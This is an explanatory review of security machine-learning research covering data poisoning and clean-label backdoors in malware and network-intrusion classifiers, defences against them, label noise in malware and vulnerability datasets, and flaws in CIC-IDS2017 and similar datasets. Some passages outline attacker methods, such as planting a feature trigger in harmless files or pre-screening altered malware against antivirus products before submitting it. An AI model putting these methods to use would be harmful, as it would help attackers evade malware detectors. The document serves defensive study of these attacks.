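Košťál and Jureček used their collection of altered malware to study a more accidental kind of poisoning. The system that labels the next training set may also mislabel as harmless some of the malware altered to evade today's detectors. They call the mislabelled share of the altered files τ (tau), which ranges from 0, when every altered file is labelled correctly, to 1, when all are labelled harmless.

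The researchers used two sets of real malware, one sorted into 17 families and the other into 14 types, such as spyware. For each set, they trained 99 LightGBM classifiers on EMBER features, one for each combination of nine proportions of altered files in the training data (from 0.1% to 20%) and eleven values of τ. They tested each classifier on ordinary files to get an F1 score and on altered malware kept out of training to get an evasion rate.

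Before any poisoning, the classifier for the family set missed 26.1% of the altered malware and had an F1 score of 0.996. When mislabelled files made up 0.5% of its training data, it missed 92.8%, but its F1 score was still 0.996. Even with 20% of the data poisoned and every added file mislabelled, the F1 score was 0.991, high enough that many developers would publish it.

The F1 score didn't change because the ordinary test set doesn't contain the altered malware. Even if altered files had made up 1% of the malicious test files, a rise in their evasion rate from 26.1% to 92.8% would have lowered the overall detection rate by only 0.67 percentage points and the F1 score by about 0.003, which a developer could easily attribute to chance. An average over all malware is therefore a poor way to notice that a detector has stopped catching one small group.

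Programs altered by the same few tools share marks, such as similar added content, that ordinary files mostly lack, so the poisoned files sit together in feature space. A tree-based classifier can split them off and give them whatever label most of them have. Poisoning half a percent of the training data can be enough because hardly any other files in that region contradict the label, and the classifier's verdicts elsewhere don't need to change.

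This also explains why the same files are useful when they are labelled correctly. With τ at 0 or 0.1, adding altered files worked as adversarial training. The classifier learned that the marks were a sign of malware, which generally lowered the evasion rate on the family set. With τ at 0.2 or higher, the evasion rate was clearly higher than before at every amount of poisoning.

Whether altered files help or harm a detector therefore depends largely on the value of τ in practice. If the antivirus products that Kozák and colleagues tested had supplied the labels, τ would have been about 0.02 for files from their trained generator and 0.12 for files altered at random. Those values are roughly in the range where the altered files do a detector more good than harm. This is reassuring about malware that ends up in training data by accident, but less so about a deliberate attacker, who can check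 each file against the antivirus products first and submit only the ones that pass.

Poisoning had a smaller effect on the second set of malware. Its classifier already missed 72.9% of altered malware before any poisoning, so poisoning could raise the miss rate by at most 27 percentage points. The classifier also tolerated more mislabelling, and the added files still helped at τ = 0.2 and sometimes at 0.3.

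Košťál and Jureček trust this second set more. They think the family set contains too many similar files, so its classifier overfit, learning details of those files that don't apply to others. That classifier caught only 27.5% of the malware in the second set, whereas the classifier trained on types caught 87.7% of the malware in the family set. The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% therefore comes from the weaker of the two classifiers.

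They also had no dates for the files, so they couldn't train on older malware and test on newer malware, as a real detector has to. After running the experiment, they found that one generator had sometimes returned the same output for many different inputs or left the file unchanged, though they expect this had little effect. I doubt the exact percentages will carry over to other detectors, but the gap between a steady F1 score and a collapsing detection rate probably will, since Yang and colleagues saw it in eight of them.

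### Backdoors in malware classifiers

An analyst who examined falsely labeled files would see that the labels were wrong. The backdoor that Severi and colleagues designed avoids this risk by using correctly labeled files. The attacker adds a trigger, which is a particular combination of values for a few features, to harmless programs and submits them, and the antivirus products label them harmless. Since the combination appears in thousands of harmless files and almost never in malware, the classifier learns to treat it as strong evidence that a file is safe.

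Severi and colleagues poisoned the original EMBER data, with 600,000 training files, by putting a trigger made of eight of the 2,351 features into 6,000 harmless files, or 1% of the total. Of the malware that an unpoisoned classifier would have caught, the resulting classifier caught less than 3% when the malware carried the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average, and the false positive rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points.

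In that test, the attacker could set any feature to any value found in harmless files. Most EMBER features are hard to control in a real program, and Severi and colleagues found only 17 that their software could reliably edit. When triggers were limited to those 17 features, the classifier still caught about 56% of the malware carrying the most effective trigger. Editing also broke some of the malware, and only 61% to 66% of the altered files still worked as intended in a sandbox. An attacker who writes new malware with the trigger in mind could presumably do better.

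Later work suggests that the choice of files matters as much as the number. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) again poisoned 1% of the training data and used only features thought to be editable. When they put triggers into randomly chosen harmless Windows files from EMBER2024, no trigger whose results they discuss succeeded more than about 17% of the time. When they chose harmless files that resembled malware, the best triggers succeeded 99% of the time. Evidently, using a newer dataset doesn't protect a detector by itself. But the researchers changed only the feature values and never built the altered programs, so the figures don't show how much of the malware would still work.

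Backdoors in network detectors seem to need even less poisoned data. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) report effective backdoors after poisoning 0.001% of the training data, or one flow in 100,000. Triggers based on timing worked best.

Some of this success may have little to do with poisoning, though. Spelter and colleagues compared their poisoned detectors with one trained on a small set of trusted data. In two examples, changing the trigger feature fooled the poisoned and trusted detectors at rates that differed by only 10 to 16 percentage points. The detectors seem to have differed more in how far the feature had to move. If so, an attacker could often have fooled the trusted detector too by making a larger change.

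### Filtering out poisoned files

The obvious remedy is to delete training files that seem out of place. Severi and colleagues tried this with an isolation forest, which picks out points that are easy to separate from the rest. The table shows the results against two of the backdoors limited to 17 features, each with 6,000 poisoned files.

| Trigger | Malware with trigger caught before filtering | Poisoned files removed | Clean harmless files removed | Malware with trigger caught after filtering |
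|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values chosen separately for each feature | 55.8% | 6,000 | 11,480 | 99.2% |
| Values that occur together in real harmless files | 83.2% | 204 | 8,927 | 83.7% |

The filter completely defeated the more damaging backdoor, but it removed about two clean files for each poisoned one. It had almost no effect on the other backdoor. It worked only when it used the 32 most important features, and found about 1% of the poisoned files when it used all the features.

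In 2020 this trade-off seemed acceptable for defenders because the backdoor that could hide was fairly weak. Utomo and colleagues' results are more worrying. On the 2018 EMBER data, one trigger that blends in succeeded 87% of the time when they put it into files resembling malware, and an isolation forest found none of the poisoned files.

Filters do no better against false labels. Yang and colleagues tried six defences, most of which delete suspicious files, and the detectors still misclassified between 82% and 87% of the targets, compared with 92% without a defence. Lan and colleagues deleted files whose labels differed from those of their nearest neighbours in feature space. The poisoned copies of TikTok were one another's nearest neighbours, so their labels matched and the filter kept them. The filter could also seriously harm a detector that nobody had attacked. One random forest's detection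 rate fell from 66.8% to 18.5% at a 0.1% false positive rate, presumably because the filter deleted unusual files needed to train the model.

Nelson and colleagues proposed judging each message by what it does to the filter instead of how it looks. Their defence trains a small filter with and without the message, and rejects the message if it causes too many new mistakes. In a preliminary test, it caught every message stuffed with common words and rejected no ordinary spam. It couldn't catch messages aimed at a single future email, because that email wasn't among those used to count mistakes.

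### Limiting and tracing what goes in

Defenders can limit how much any one source contributes to training without having to recognise poison. Yang and colleagues recommend finding groups of nearly identical files and capping how many go into training, or how much weight they get. They didn't test this, but their detectors misclassified 92% of targets with 100 poisoned files per target and 56% with five. These results suggest that a cap of five would help but not solve the problem. Five copies were also enough for Lan and colleagues to get TikTok flagged at the looser threshold.

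A cap on similar files wouldn't stop a backdoor, because the attacker can put the same trigger into thousands of dissimilar programs. Limiting how many files each submitter can supply might stop it, although an attacker with enough accounts could still get around the limit. If no account could supply more than 0.01% of a 600,000-file training set, an attacker would need 100 accounts to plant 6,000 files.

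Provenance records, which show where each file and label came from and when, are mainly useful after something has gone wrong. Marshall and colleagues advise developers to assume that their training data are already poisoned, and to be able to trace bad data to its source, isolate it and go back to an earlier model. Without records, a developer who discovers a backdoor may have to throw away the whole collection. Records also let developers treat public submissions with more suspicion than files from a trusted source. Yang and colleagues suggest further checks, such as running a file in a sandbox, when antivirus products disagree about it or its label suddenly changes.

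The easiest defence may be a better test set. A developer who kept a few hundred correctly labelled files from each evasion tool, and reported the detection rate on them separately, would almost certainly notice a rise in evasion from 26.1% to 92.8%. Testing a new model on widely used legitimate programs would show that it had started blocking TikTok. The test files have to stay out of the training data, and their labels can't come from the antivirus products that supplied the poisoned labels.

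Such tests can find only the failures that someone thought to include, so finding a backdoor with an unknown trigger requires a search. Spelter and colleagues change one feature at a time and compare how the suspect detector and the one trained on trusted data respond. In their three examples, the poisoned feature produced the largest difference between the detectors twice and the second largest once. This method could miss a trigger that works only when several features change together, and it requires some data that the attacker couldn't have touched.

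### Do attackers control enough data?

These results may not matter in practice, because in every one the researchers put the poisoned data into the training set themselves. Poisoning one percent of a commercial training set of 100 million files would take a million files, compared with 6,000 for EMBER. A company might also remove duplicates, scan files again after a few weeks or have someone review them, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test their attack against any of these measures.

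I find this objection fairly convincing for indiscriminate poisoning, and for backdoors that need 1% of the data. A million unusual submissions would be expensive to produce and hard to overlook. The objection is weaker for targeted poisoning, because it is unclear whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of files. If the attacker needs a fixed share, 0.06% of 100 million files is 60,000 for each target. If the attacker only needs to outnumber the few files that resemble the target, 100 might still be enough however large the collection grows. The experiments can't settle this because they varied the amount of poison but not the size of the training set.

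Network detectors are harder still to poison, because their training data often come from inside the organisation and an attacker has to get traffic both recorded and labelled as harmless. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) notes that researchers consider backdoors hard to plant in these systems, but suggests that an attacker could upload a poisoned copy of a popular dataset to a public hosting site, or infiltrate or bribe a company that labels data. Both are plausible, and uploading a poisoned dataset would cost very little. But an organisation can largely avoid that attack by checking that its copy matches the original, and a detector trained only on the organisation's own traffic isn't exposed to it.

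## Wrong labels in malware and vulnerability data

Label noise means wrong labels in the training or test data, such as malware marked harmless. It is common in security because nobody has time to examine millions of files or functions by hand, so developers label them with automatic rules. Attackers can exploit weaknesses in those rules to get data mislabelled, but the rules also make many mistakes when no attacker is involved.

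### How labels are produced

Researchers usually label a file as malicious if the number of antivirus products on VirusTotal that flag it meets a chosen threshold. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained their method, 82 used a threshold, and 50 of those set it at one, so a single product's mistake could cause a harmless program to be labeled as malware. All but 11 of the 115 papers relied on a single set of scan results.

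Many datasets also give each malicious file a family name, which groups it with related malware. Antivirus companies often use different names for the same family, so software has to reconcile them. According to *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the standard tool is AVClass, which removes generic words, merges known aliases and works out a family name from the rest. A newer tool, ClarAVy, also gives each name a confidence score.

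Software that looks for vulnerabilities in source code learns from functions, the named blocks that make up a program, labelled vulnerable or safe. Most of the labels come from past repairs. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) describes how three widely used datasets derive them. Big-Vul follows links from public vulnerability reports to the code changes that fixed them. It marks every function that a fix altered as vulnerable, and every other function in the same files as safe. Devign's creators searched for fixes by keyword and then checked the results by hand. D2A uses an automatic code checker and counts a warning as a real vulnerability if it disappears after a fix.

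### Changing verdicts and repeated votes

Zhu and colleagues had 65 antivirus products scan 14,423 new Windows files every day for over a year. After day 50, at least one product changed its verdict on about 91% of the files. The products reversed more than half of all changes the next day. Most changes followed an update to the product, but in 15% of cases the same version of a product gave a different verdict on the same file. Verdicts on Android apps are no steadier. *Maat* (2020) compares scans made two weeks apart in April 2019 and finds that only 15% of apps had exactly the same verdicts both times.

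Voting hides most of this instability. Zhu and colleagues found that the combined label usually stayed the same over time with any threshold from 2 to 39, but not with a threshold of 1. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) reports that thresholds from three to six worked best on apps that people had labelled by hand, although their accuracy still varied with the date of the scan. EMBER2024's 90-day delay gave antivirus companies time to notice malware they had missed, but Zhu and colleagues found that individual products kept changing their verdicts throughout the study.

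A stable label can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues took two harmless programs and disguised their code with tools that legitimate companies also use to protect their software from copying. Several antivirus products, including four of the nine that other researchers had considered especially trustworthy, flagged many of the resulting files. A detector trained on such verdicts would learn to treat disguised code as malicious. The VirusTotal versions of these products also tended to catch more malware and raise more false alarms than the desktop versions.

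Voting works best if the products make their mistakes independently. Suppose five products each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five flag a given harmless file is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. If all five use the same underlying scanner, the chance is one in 100, and requiring five votes is no safer than requiring one. Zhu and colleagues found that five real products, BitDefender, GData, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan, gave very similar verdicts on both Windows and Android files. They recommend giving less weight to such "redundant votes", and EMBER2024 avoids some of them by requiring votes from five unrelated products.

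*Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) summarises work by Zhu and colleagues as showing that antivirus companies widely copy one another's labels. Zhu and colleagues were more cautious, noting that although some products tended to change their verdicts after others did, both might be reacting to the same outside blacklist at different speeds. In either case, the later verdict adds little new evidence.

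### Small error rates and rare threats

Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 records, of which 1,000 are malicious. The labelling rule catches all 1,000 but also marks 0.1% of the 999,000 harmless records, or 999, as malicious. The labels are 99.9% accurate overall, yet about half of the 1,999 examples of attacks used to train a detector are harmless. For 99% of the malicious labels to be right, the rule could wrongly mark only about one harmless record in 100,000.

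Labeling errors like these also distort test results. A perfect detector would flag the 1,000 real threats and pass the 999 harmless records mislabeled as malicious, so its measured detection rate would be about 50%. Balancing the data afterwards doesn't help, because if a developer drew 1,000 records with each label, about half of the "malicious" ones would still be harmless.

*Android Malware Detection with Weak Ground Truth Data* takes the opposite view, that malicious labels are much more reliable than harmless ones, because an app that looks harmless may be malware that nobody has detected. This view is reasonable for a collection with plenty of malware and a strict voting rule. But in the million-record example, even if the rule also missed 10% of the malicious records, only 100 of about 998,000 harmless labels would be wrong.

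### Random and systematic errors

The damage from wrong labels can depend on how they are distributed as well as how many there are. A dataset might contain ten malware families of 1,000 files each, with 1,000 of the 10,000 files mislabeled as harmless. If the errors are random, about 100 files in each family are mislabeled, and a classifier can usually learn the right answer from the other 900. If all the errors fall in one family, the classifier learns to treat that family as harmless.

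Bai and colleagues compared automatically assigned family names with those given by experts for 8,172 malicious Android apps. The expert names came from 276 published reports by security companies and independent analysts. Among the apps that each tool named, ClarAVy conflicted with the experts on 37%, AVClass2 (a later version of AVClass) on 43%, and the antivirus product Kaspersky on 55%.

Agreement between AVClass2 and ClarAVy was weak evidence that a name was right. The two tools gave the same wrong name to 25% of the files that both had named. The reported figures imply that when the tools agreed, they were wrong about 31% of the time. Both work from the same VirusTotal scans, which makes shared errors less surprising.

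Nearly all of these errors concern which malware a file is, not whether it is malware. The two tools treated only 37 of the 8,172 files as undetected. Some of the conflicts may also be disagreements over names. For example, ClarAVy often labelled the banking malware Godfather as Cerberus, the older program it descends from. Bai and colleagues accept that expert reports can also be wrong, and that some of the analysts who wrote them may have relied on the same antivirus products.

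To find out whether the rate or the structure of the errors does more harm, the researchers trained classifiers on four versions of the labels and tested each against the experts' names. Two versions used the experts' names and the automatic names. The other two had artificial errors at the same rate as the automatic labels. One assigned the wrong family at random, and the other followed the source's usual confusions, such as Godfather with Cerberus. The table gives the percentage accuracy of one classifier, AndMFC. The second column shows how many of the automatic names were right.

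| Source of names | Names matching the experts | Trained on expert names | Random errors | Typical confusions | Real automatic names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 44.8 | 96.8 | 81.4 | 54.2 | 44.5 |
| AVClass2 | 57.5 | 96.7 | 86.0 | 79.8 | 56.6 |
| ClarAVy | 62.9 | 96.8 | 88.1 | 84.6 | 62.2 |

The classifier was still right 81% of the time when more than half of its training labels were wrong at random. When it was trained on Kaspersky's actual labels, its accuracy was 44.5%, almost exactly the same as Kaspersky's own, because it had learned Kaspersky's mistakes. For all three sources, random errors at the same rate account for only 25% to 30% of the lost accuracy, so most of the loss came from the structure of the errors. The second classifier showed the same pattern.

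Real errors did even more damage than the artificial confusions, probably because they are consistent. If a source hardly ever uses a family's proper name, a classifier trained on that source is unlikely to learn it. This consistency also means that the table exaggerates the damage for some purposes. Bai and colleagues also scored AndMFC only on whether it grouped related files together, whatever it called them. On that measure, training on ClarAVy's names gave an F1 score of 86%, compared with 97% for the experts' names. Wrong names matter a great deal to someone tracing who is behind an attack, but less to someone who only wants to group similar files.

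### Safe code marked as vulnerable

Vulnerability labels seem to be less accurate than malware verdicts. Croft and colleagues took 70 functions marked vulnerable from each of four datasets, and two of the researchers independently checked whether each function was connected to the reported flaw. The labels were right for 80% of the Devign sample, 54% of Big-Vul and 29% of D2A, give or take about 10 percentage points. The fourth dataset, Juliet, had no errors in the sample, but it consists of artificial programs written to contain known flaws.

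The errors follow from the labelling rules. Programmers often tidy up code or make unrelated changes while fixing a vulnerability, and Big-Vul marks everything they changed as vulnerable. Almost half of its errors arose instead because the dataset's creators had linked a report to the wrong fix. Most of the supposed fixes in D2A weren't security fixes. Software had picked them by words such as "memory", which programmers use for many other reasons.

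These checks covered only the functions marked vulnerable. The "safe" labels are harder to check, because a function counts as safe if nobody has reported a flaw in it yet. In earlier work, Croft and colleagues found at least twice as many undiscovered vulnerabilities as known ones in a dataset.

When a leading model, LineVul, was tested against the corrected labels, its precision fell by 29% on Devign, 50% on Big-Vul and 80% on D2A. These falls roughly match the share of wrong labels in each dataset, because every function in the test had originally been marked vulnerable and the model's precision was therefore certain to be 100% before the correction. The falls were slightly larger than that share, which suggests that the model was a little more likely to flag the mislabelled functions than the truly vulnerable ones.

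Later work has found more of the same problems. *R+R* (2025) examines data for training software that repairs vulnerabilities, and describes flaws tagged as the wrong type, correct code marked as faulty, and incomplete fixes. In *Leveraging Self-Paced Learning for Software Vulnerability Detection*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a Big-Vul entry where the code change appears to do little more than rename some functions, and nine entries where the code hadn't changed.

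Cheng and colleagues tried to limit the damage by training a model on easy examples first and gradually adding harder ones, since mislabeled examples tend to look hard. This raised the F1 score by 2.0 to 3.6 percentage points on three datasets. On Big-Vul, the model reached an F1 score of 89.2% and a precision of 96.1%, so it flagged about 83% of the functions marked vulnerable. But if only 54% of the functions marked vulnerable really are, at least a third of the model's alerts must be false, and nearly all of these count as correct in the test. The model's precision of 90.9% on OpenHarmony, a separate group of software projects, is more encouraging.

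### Whether cleaning helps

Deleting obviously wrong labels can help, though test results may overstate the improvement. Nearly half of the entries in D2A had an exact copy with the opposite label, and the model that Croft and colleagues trained on the raw data found no vulnerabilities. After they deleted the contradictory entries, it found about 60%. Most of that improvement depended on near-copies with the same label, which D2A also contains. When the researchers removed from the test any function that resembled one in the training data, the detection rate fell from 63% to 5%.

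Most mislabeled samples have no exact copy with a different label, so cleaning methods have to guess which labels are wrong. *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports good results from RoMaC, a system that sorts Android malware into families. RoMaC sets aside the 10% of training files whose labels its model fits worst, and replaces those labels with the model's predictions where the model's confidence is high. It then combines six models that give different weights to rare families.

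To create label errors, the researchers disguised the code of some apps. When they disguised 70% of them, RoMaC raised the F1 score, averaged equally over all families, from 0.442 to 0.528. The gain was larger when they disguised none, from 0.658 to 0.794, so much of the benefit probably comes from combining models and putting more emphasis on rare families. The family labels in this experiment also came from AVClass, so RoMaC scores higher when it agrees with AVClass, even where AVClass is wrong.

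Other work gives more reason to doubt that methods designed for random label errors can handle real ones. *Mitigating Emergent Malware Label Noise in DNN Based Android Malware Detection* (2025) reports that MalWhiteout, a leading method for cleaning labels, worked well on random errors but less well on new kinds of malware that antivirus products had missed. In *From Grim Reality to Practical Solution*, several methods that had worked on images and text all failed to solve the problem for malware, mainly because so many labels were wrong and some malware families were much larger than others.

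The largest test of label cleaning found no benefit. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026) studied 870,514 apps from Google's app store. The labels record whether an app had disappeared from the store by a second visit. Researchers use them to predict which apps break Google's rules, but they are a poor guide because developers also withdraw apps voluntarily, and some apps that break the rules haven't been caught yet.

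The researchers looked for suspect labels in three ways. They flagged apps that were unusual for their label, apps whose nearest neighbours mostly had the opposite label, and apps that a simple classifier gave the opposite label. They then deleted the flagged apps from the training data and retrained the model. The table gives the AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen removed app higher than a randomly chosen surviving one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

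| Apps deleted | Share of training data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.791 |
| Flagged by all three methods | 0.9% | 0.790 |
| Unusual for their label | 5.0% | 0.788 |
| Neighbours disagree | 26.7% | 0.785 |
| Classifier disagrees | 30.4% | 0.768 |
| Flagged by any method | 45.2% | 0.769 |

The most suspicious group made up less than 1% of the training data, which was too small to matter much even if all its labels were wrong. The larger groups were big enough to make a difference, but they must have included many correctly labelled apps that were hard to classify and were needed to train the model. Reversing the suspect labels instead of deleting the apps made almost no difference either.

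Errors in the test set could also hide a real improvement. If 10 of every 100 test labels are wrong, a model that classifies every app correctly scores 90%, while a model that has learned the same errors from its training data scores 100%. Cleaning only the training data could therefore improve a model but lower its score. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues left the test labels alone because cleaning them with the same methods would have made the test circular, and they acknowledge that errors in those labels could explain their negative result. They also didn't test the small differences in AUC for statistical significance.

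The evidence doesn't prove that the suspect labels were wrong. The researchers offered as their strongest evidence a model trained only on apps flagged by all three methods, which had an AUC of 0.25, far worse than guessing. But they had chosen those apps because the labels contradicted the usual pattern, so a model trained on them would learn the reverse of that pattern even if every label were correct. A comparison with outside malware scans is better evidence. The flagged apps appeared less than half as often as expected among the removed apps that the scans most firmly confirmed as malicious.

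Bai and colleagues avoided the problem of a faulty test set in AndroTruth by testing every model against the experts' names. They tried cleaning the data by keeping only the files for which ClarAVy's confidence was at least 0.6, which left 2,662 of the 8,172 files, or about a third. Models trained on ClarAVy's names then grouped related malware almost as well as models trained on the experts' names, but their F1 scores for the exact names, averaged over families, were still 37 to 40 percentage points lower. Filtering by confidence can't correct wrong names, whereas replacing ClarAVy's names with the experts' across the whole dataset raised accuracy from about 60% to 97%.

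Expert labels are expensive, but a developer doesn't need them for every record. In the million-record example, a person who spent ten minutes on each of the 1,999 "malicious" labels could check them all in about 42 eight-hour shifts. That would remove every false "malicious" label, but it wouldn't find any malware among the records marked harmless.

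## Network traffic datasets that misrepresent real attacks

Researchers who study network attacks often have no real examples to work with. Recorded traffic contains private messages and business secrets, so organisations seldom release it, and researchers struggle to tell afterwards which connections belonged to an attack. Most public datasets therefore come from laboratories, where researchers build a small network, run software that imitates ordinary users, and launch attacks at times they choose. They can publish and label this traffic, but a detector trained on it may learn the peculiarities of the laboratory instead of the signs of an attack.

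The best-studied example is CIC-IDS2017 (also written CICIDS2017), which the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded over five days in July 2017. In *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets* (2023), Catillo, Pecchia and Villano call it the most commonly used dataset of its kind. It has about 2.8 million records, but its normal traffic imitates only 25 users. According to the institute's *IDS 2017* page, its creators chose its attacks from a 2016 McAfee report on the most common ones.

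### How packets become labelled records

Computers send data in small blocks called packets, and a recording tool copies the packets that cross the network. A program called CICFlowMeter then groups the packets into flows. The packets in a flow have the same two addresses, two ports (numbers that identify a service or program) and protocol. The program calculates about 80 features for each flow, such as its duration and average packet length, and the dataset's creators label it. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) reports mistakes throughout this process.

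The most widespread mistake was that CICFlowMeter ended a flow at the first FIN packet. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most web and email traffic, each side sends a FIN packet when it has nothing more to send, and the connection closes once both have done so. The leftover packets, usually two, became a separate record with the same label. If the connection was part of an attack, the dataset gained a second "attack" that consisted only of two machines closing a connection. These leftovers made up 25.9% of all records.

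Flows were labeled by address and time, so any flow between the attacker's machine and the victim's during an attack counted as malicious, even if it was harmless. For example, infected machines tried to contact the server that controlled their botnet (a group of hijacked computers), but the server rejected about two thirds of the connections. The dataset labels these rejected connections as botnet traffic. Some attacks also took a web server offline, and each failed connection to it after that counted as another attack.

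DoS Hulk, the most common attack in the dataset, didn't work as intended. It is supposed to hold connections open until a server can accept no more, but the version the dataset's creators used instructed the server to close each one.

*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* (Lanvin et al., 2022) reports duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order, and attacks that the dataset's creators carried out but did not label correctly. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (Pekar and Jozsa, 2024) found that the duplicates made up 3.6% to 6.1% of packets, depending on the day. Duplicates inflate a flow's packet count, and misordered packets distort the measured time between packets.

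Engelen and colleagues repaired CICFlowMeter and rebuilt the dataset from the original recordings. They also applied the label "attempted" to attack flows in which the attacker had sent no data, and treated these flows as harmless in their tests. They trained a random forest on 75% of each version of the dataset and tested it on the rest.

| Attack | Records, original | Records, corrected | Precision, original → corrected | Detection rate, original → corrected |
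|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.92 → 1.00 | 0.45 → 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 151 | 0.70 → 1.00 | 0.85 → 0.91 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.52 → 1.00 | 0.11 → 0.67 |
| DoS Hulk | 230,124 | 158,469 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

Correcting the dataset more than doubled the detection rate for botnet traffic, but the average F1 score over all traffic stayed at 0.99 because the attacks whose detection improved most made up so little of the data. In the original data, the forest had identified botnets by the presence of RST packets, which abort a connection, so it was really recognising failed connections. In the corrected data, the absence of RST packets indicated botnet traffic.

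The new scores make the corrected dataset look somewhat better than it is. Relabelling moved many of the most confusing flows out of the attack classes, which makes the remaining attacks easier to identify. The test set also contained only about seven examples of cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page). But Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, rebuilt the features with a different tool and also report improvements for every algorithm they tested.

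Researchers still use CIC-IDS2017. Zaro used a corrected version in 2026, but others seem not to have switched. *Hybrid Topological Data Analysis and LSTM Networks for Enhanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) calls the dataset a top standard and gives its size as over 2.8 million flows, which matches the original. Engelen and colleagues found the same flow-construction problem in its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which elShehaby and Matrawy used in their retraining experiment.

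### Do the errors matter?

Pekar and Jozsa give some reason to think that the errors do little harm. They reprocessed the recordings with another tool, NFStream, to make two new versions of the dataset. One ends a flow at the first FIN or RST packet, as they say commercial tools usually do, and the other doesn't. They trained random forests on these two versions, the original dataset, and Engelen's and Lanvin's corrected versions, and the forests scored highly on all five. Pekar and Jozsa didn't find the large gains reported for the earlier corrections, and they noticed new faults in those corrections, such as single flows with over 100 FIN or RST packets.

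These results conflict less than they seem to, because Engelen and colleagues' overall score didn't change either. The more important question is why a random forest scores so well on flawed data. It might be learning real signs of attack despite the errors, as a classifier can when errors are random. Or the task might be so easy that almost any version of the data produces a high score.

The data for Thursday favour the second explanation. Lanvin and colleagues' version labels about 64,000 of that day's flows as part of a port scan, in which an attacker checks which services a machine is running. Engelen and colleagues' version labels the scan as harmless, and it would make up nearly 18% of that day's harmless flows. Pekar and Jozsa found high accuracy on Thursday with both versions. The forest evidently learned to classify the scan as it was labelled, and it scored well either way because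 the test set contained the same labels.

In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues provide more direct evidence by repeating a test of CADE, a system meant to detect attacks unlike any in its training data, on the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset. The original test included the time of each flow, which nearly reveals the correct label, as it may have done for Raj and colleagues' random forest. The table shows CADE's F1 score for three attacks, each left out of training in turn.

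| Attack left out | Original data, with times | Corrected data, with times | Original data, without times | Corrected data, without times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| DoS Hulk | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Password guessing over SSH | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

With timestamps included, the scores for the first two attacks are almost the same on flawed and corrected data. Without timestamps, correcting the data raises the score for infiltration from 0.05 to nearly 1. The timestamps had hidden serious errors in the data. They also hid a weakness in the detector, which failed on password guessing without timestamps even when the data was corrected.

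High scores on the flawed versions therefore don't show that the errors are harmless. A better test would train a detector on flawed data and test it on corrected data, much as Bai and colleagues tested malware classifiers against the names experts gave the malware. Pekar and Jozsa warn that a good score can hide bad data. They also found that two simpler kinds of model varied more between versions than the forest did.

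### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but has nothing to do with how the attack works. If every attack comes from one machine, a model only has to learn that machine's address. Engelen and colleagues advise removing addresses, source ports and timestamps before training, and consider it debatable whether to keep the destination port, which shows what service the traffic was for. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that features based on addresses and timestamps also give away labels in a modern dataset of traffic from smart devices.

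Some shortcuts are harder to spot. Each packet carries a counter called time-to-live (TTL), which usually starts at 64 on Linux and Mac computers and 128 on Windows, and falls by one at each router. The TTL therefore indicates what kind of machine sent the packet and roughly how far away it was. Flood and colleagues could separate attacks from harmless traffic in UNSW-NB15, another popular dataset, with 98% accuracy using only the TTL and protocol features. This may not work on a real network, where an attacker could easily have the same operating system as everyone else.

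Yan, Lang and Li (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection*, found an even simpler shortcut in CIC-IDS2017. Searching for three consecutive packets with lengths of 60, 182 and 60 finds 88.57% of the botnet traffic with 93.34% precision. On a real network, one lost packet would break the pattern. In their tests, LUCID, a neural network for detecting denial-of-service attacks, scored an F1 of 94.89% on one dataset, but below 50% after they altered or removed the features that served as shortcuts.

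Flood and colleagues examined seven datasets by hand, identified six common problems, and developed a measure for each. They call these problems "bad design smells", a software engineering term for signs of questionable design.

| Problem | What the measure calculates | An extreme result |
|---|---|---|
| Highly dependent features | The best F1 score a random forest can reach with a single feature | 1.0 for DoS Hulk in CIC-IDS2017 |
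| Poor data diversity | The average similarity of flows within clusters of an attack class | 0.99 for port scans in CIC-IDS2017 |
| Traffic collapse, often because an attack failed | The share of nearly identical pairs in the most uniform cluster | 100% for botnet traffic in CIC-IDS2017 |
| Wrong labels | The share of flows whose nearest neighbours mostly have another label | 81% for infiltration in CIC-IDS2017 |
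| Unclear ground truth | The share of flows sent to ports for routine background services | 98% for "generic" attacks in UNSW-NB15 |
| Artificial diversity | The share of packets sent again after apparent loss, which rarely exceeds 3% in normal traffic | Over 34% in Bot-IoT |

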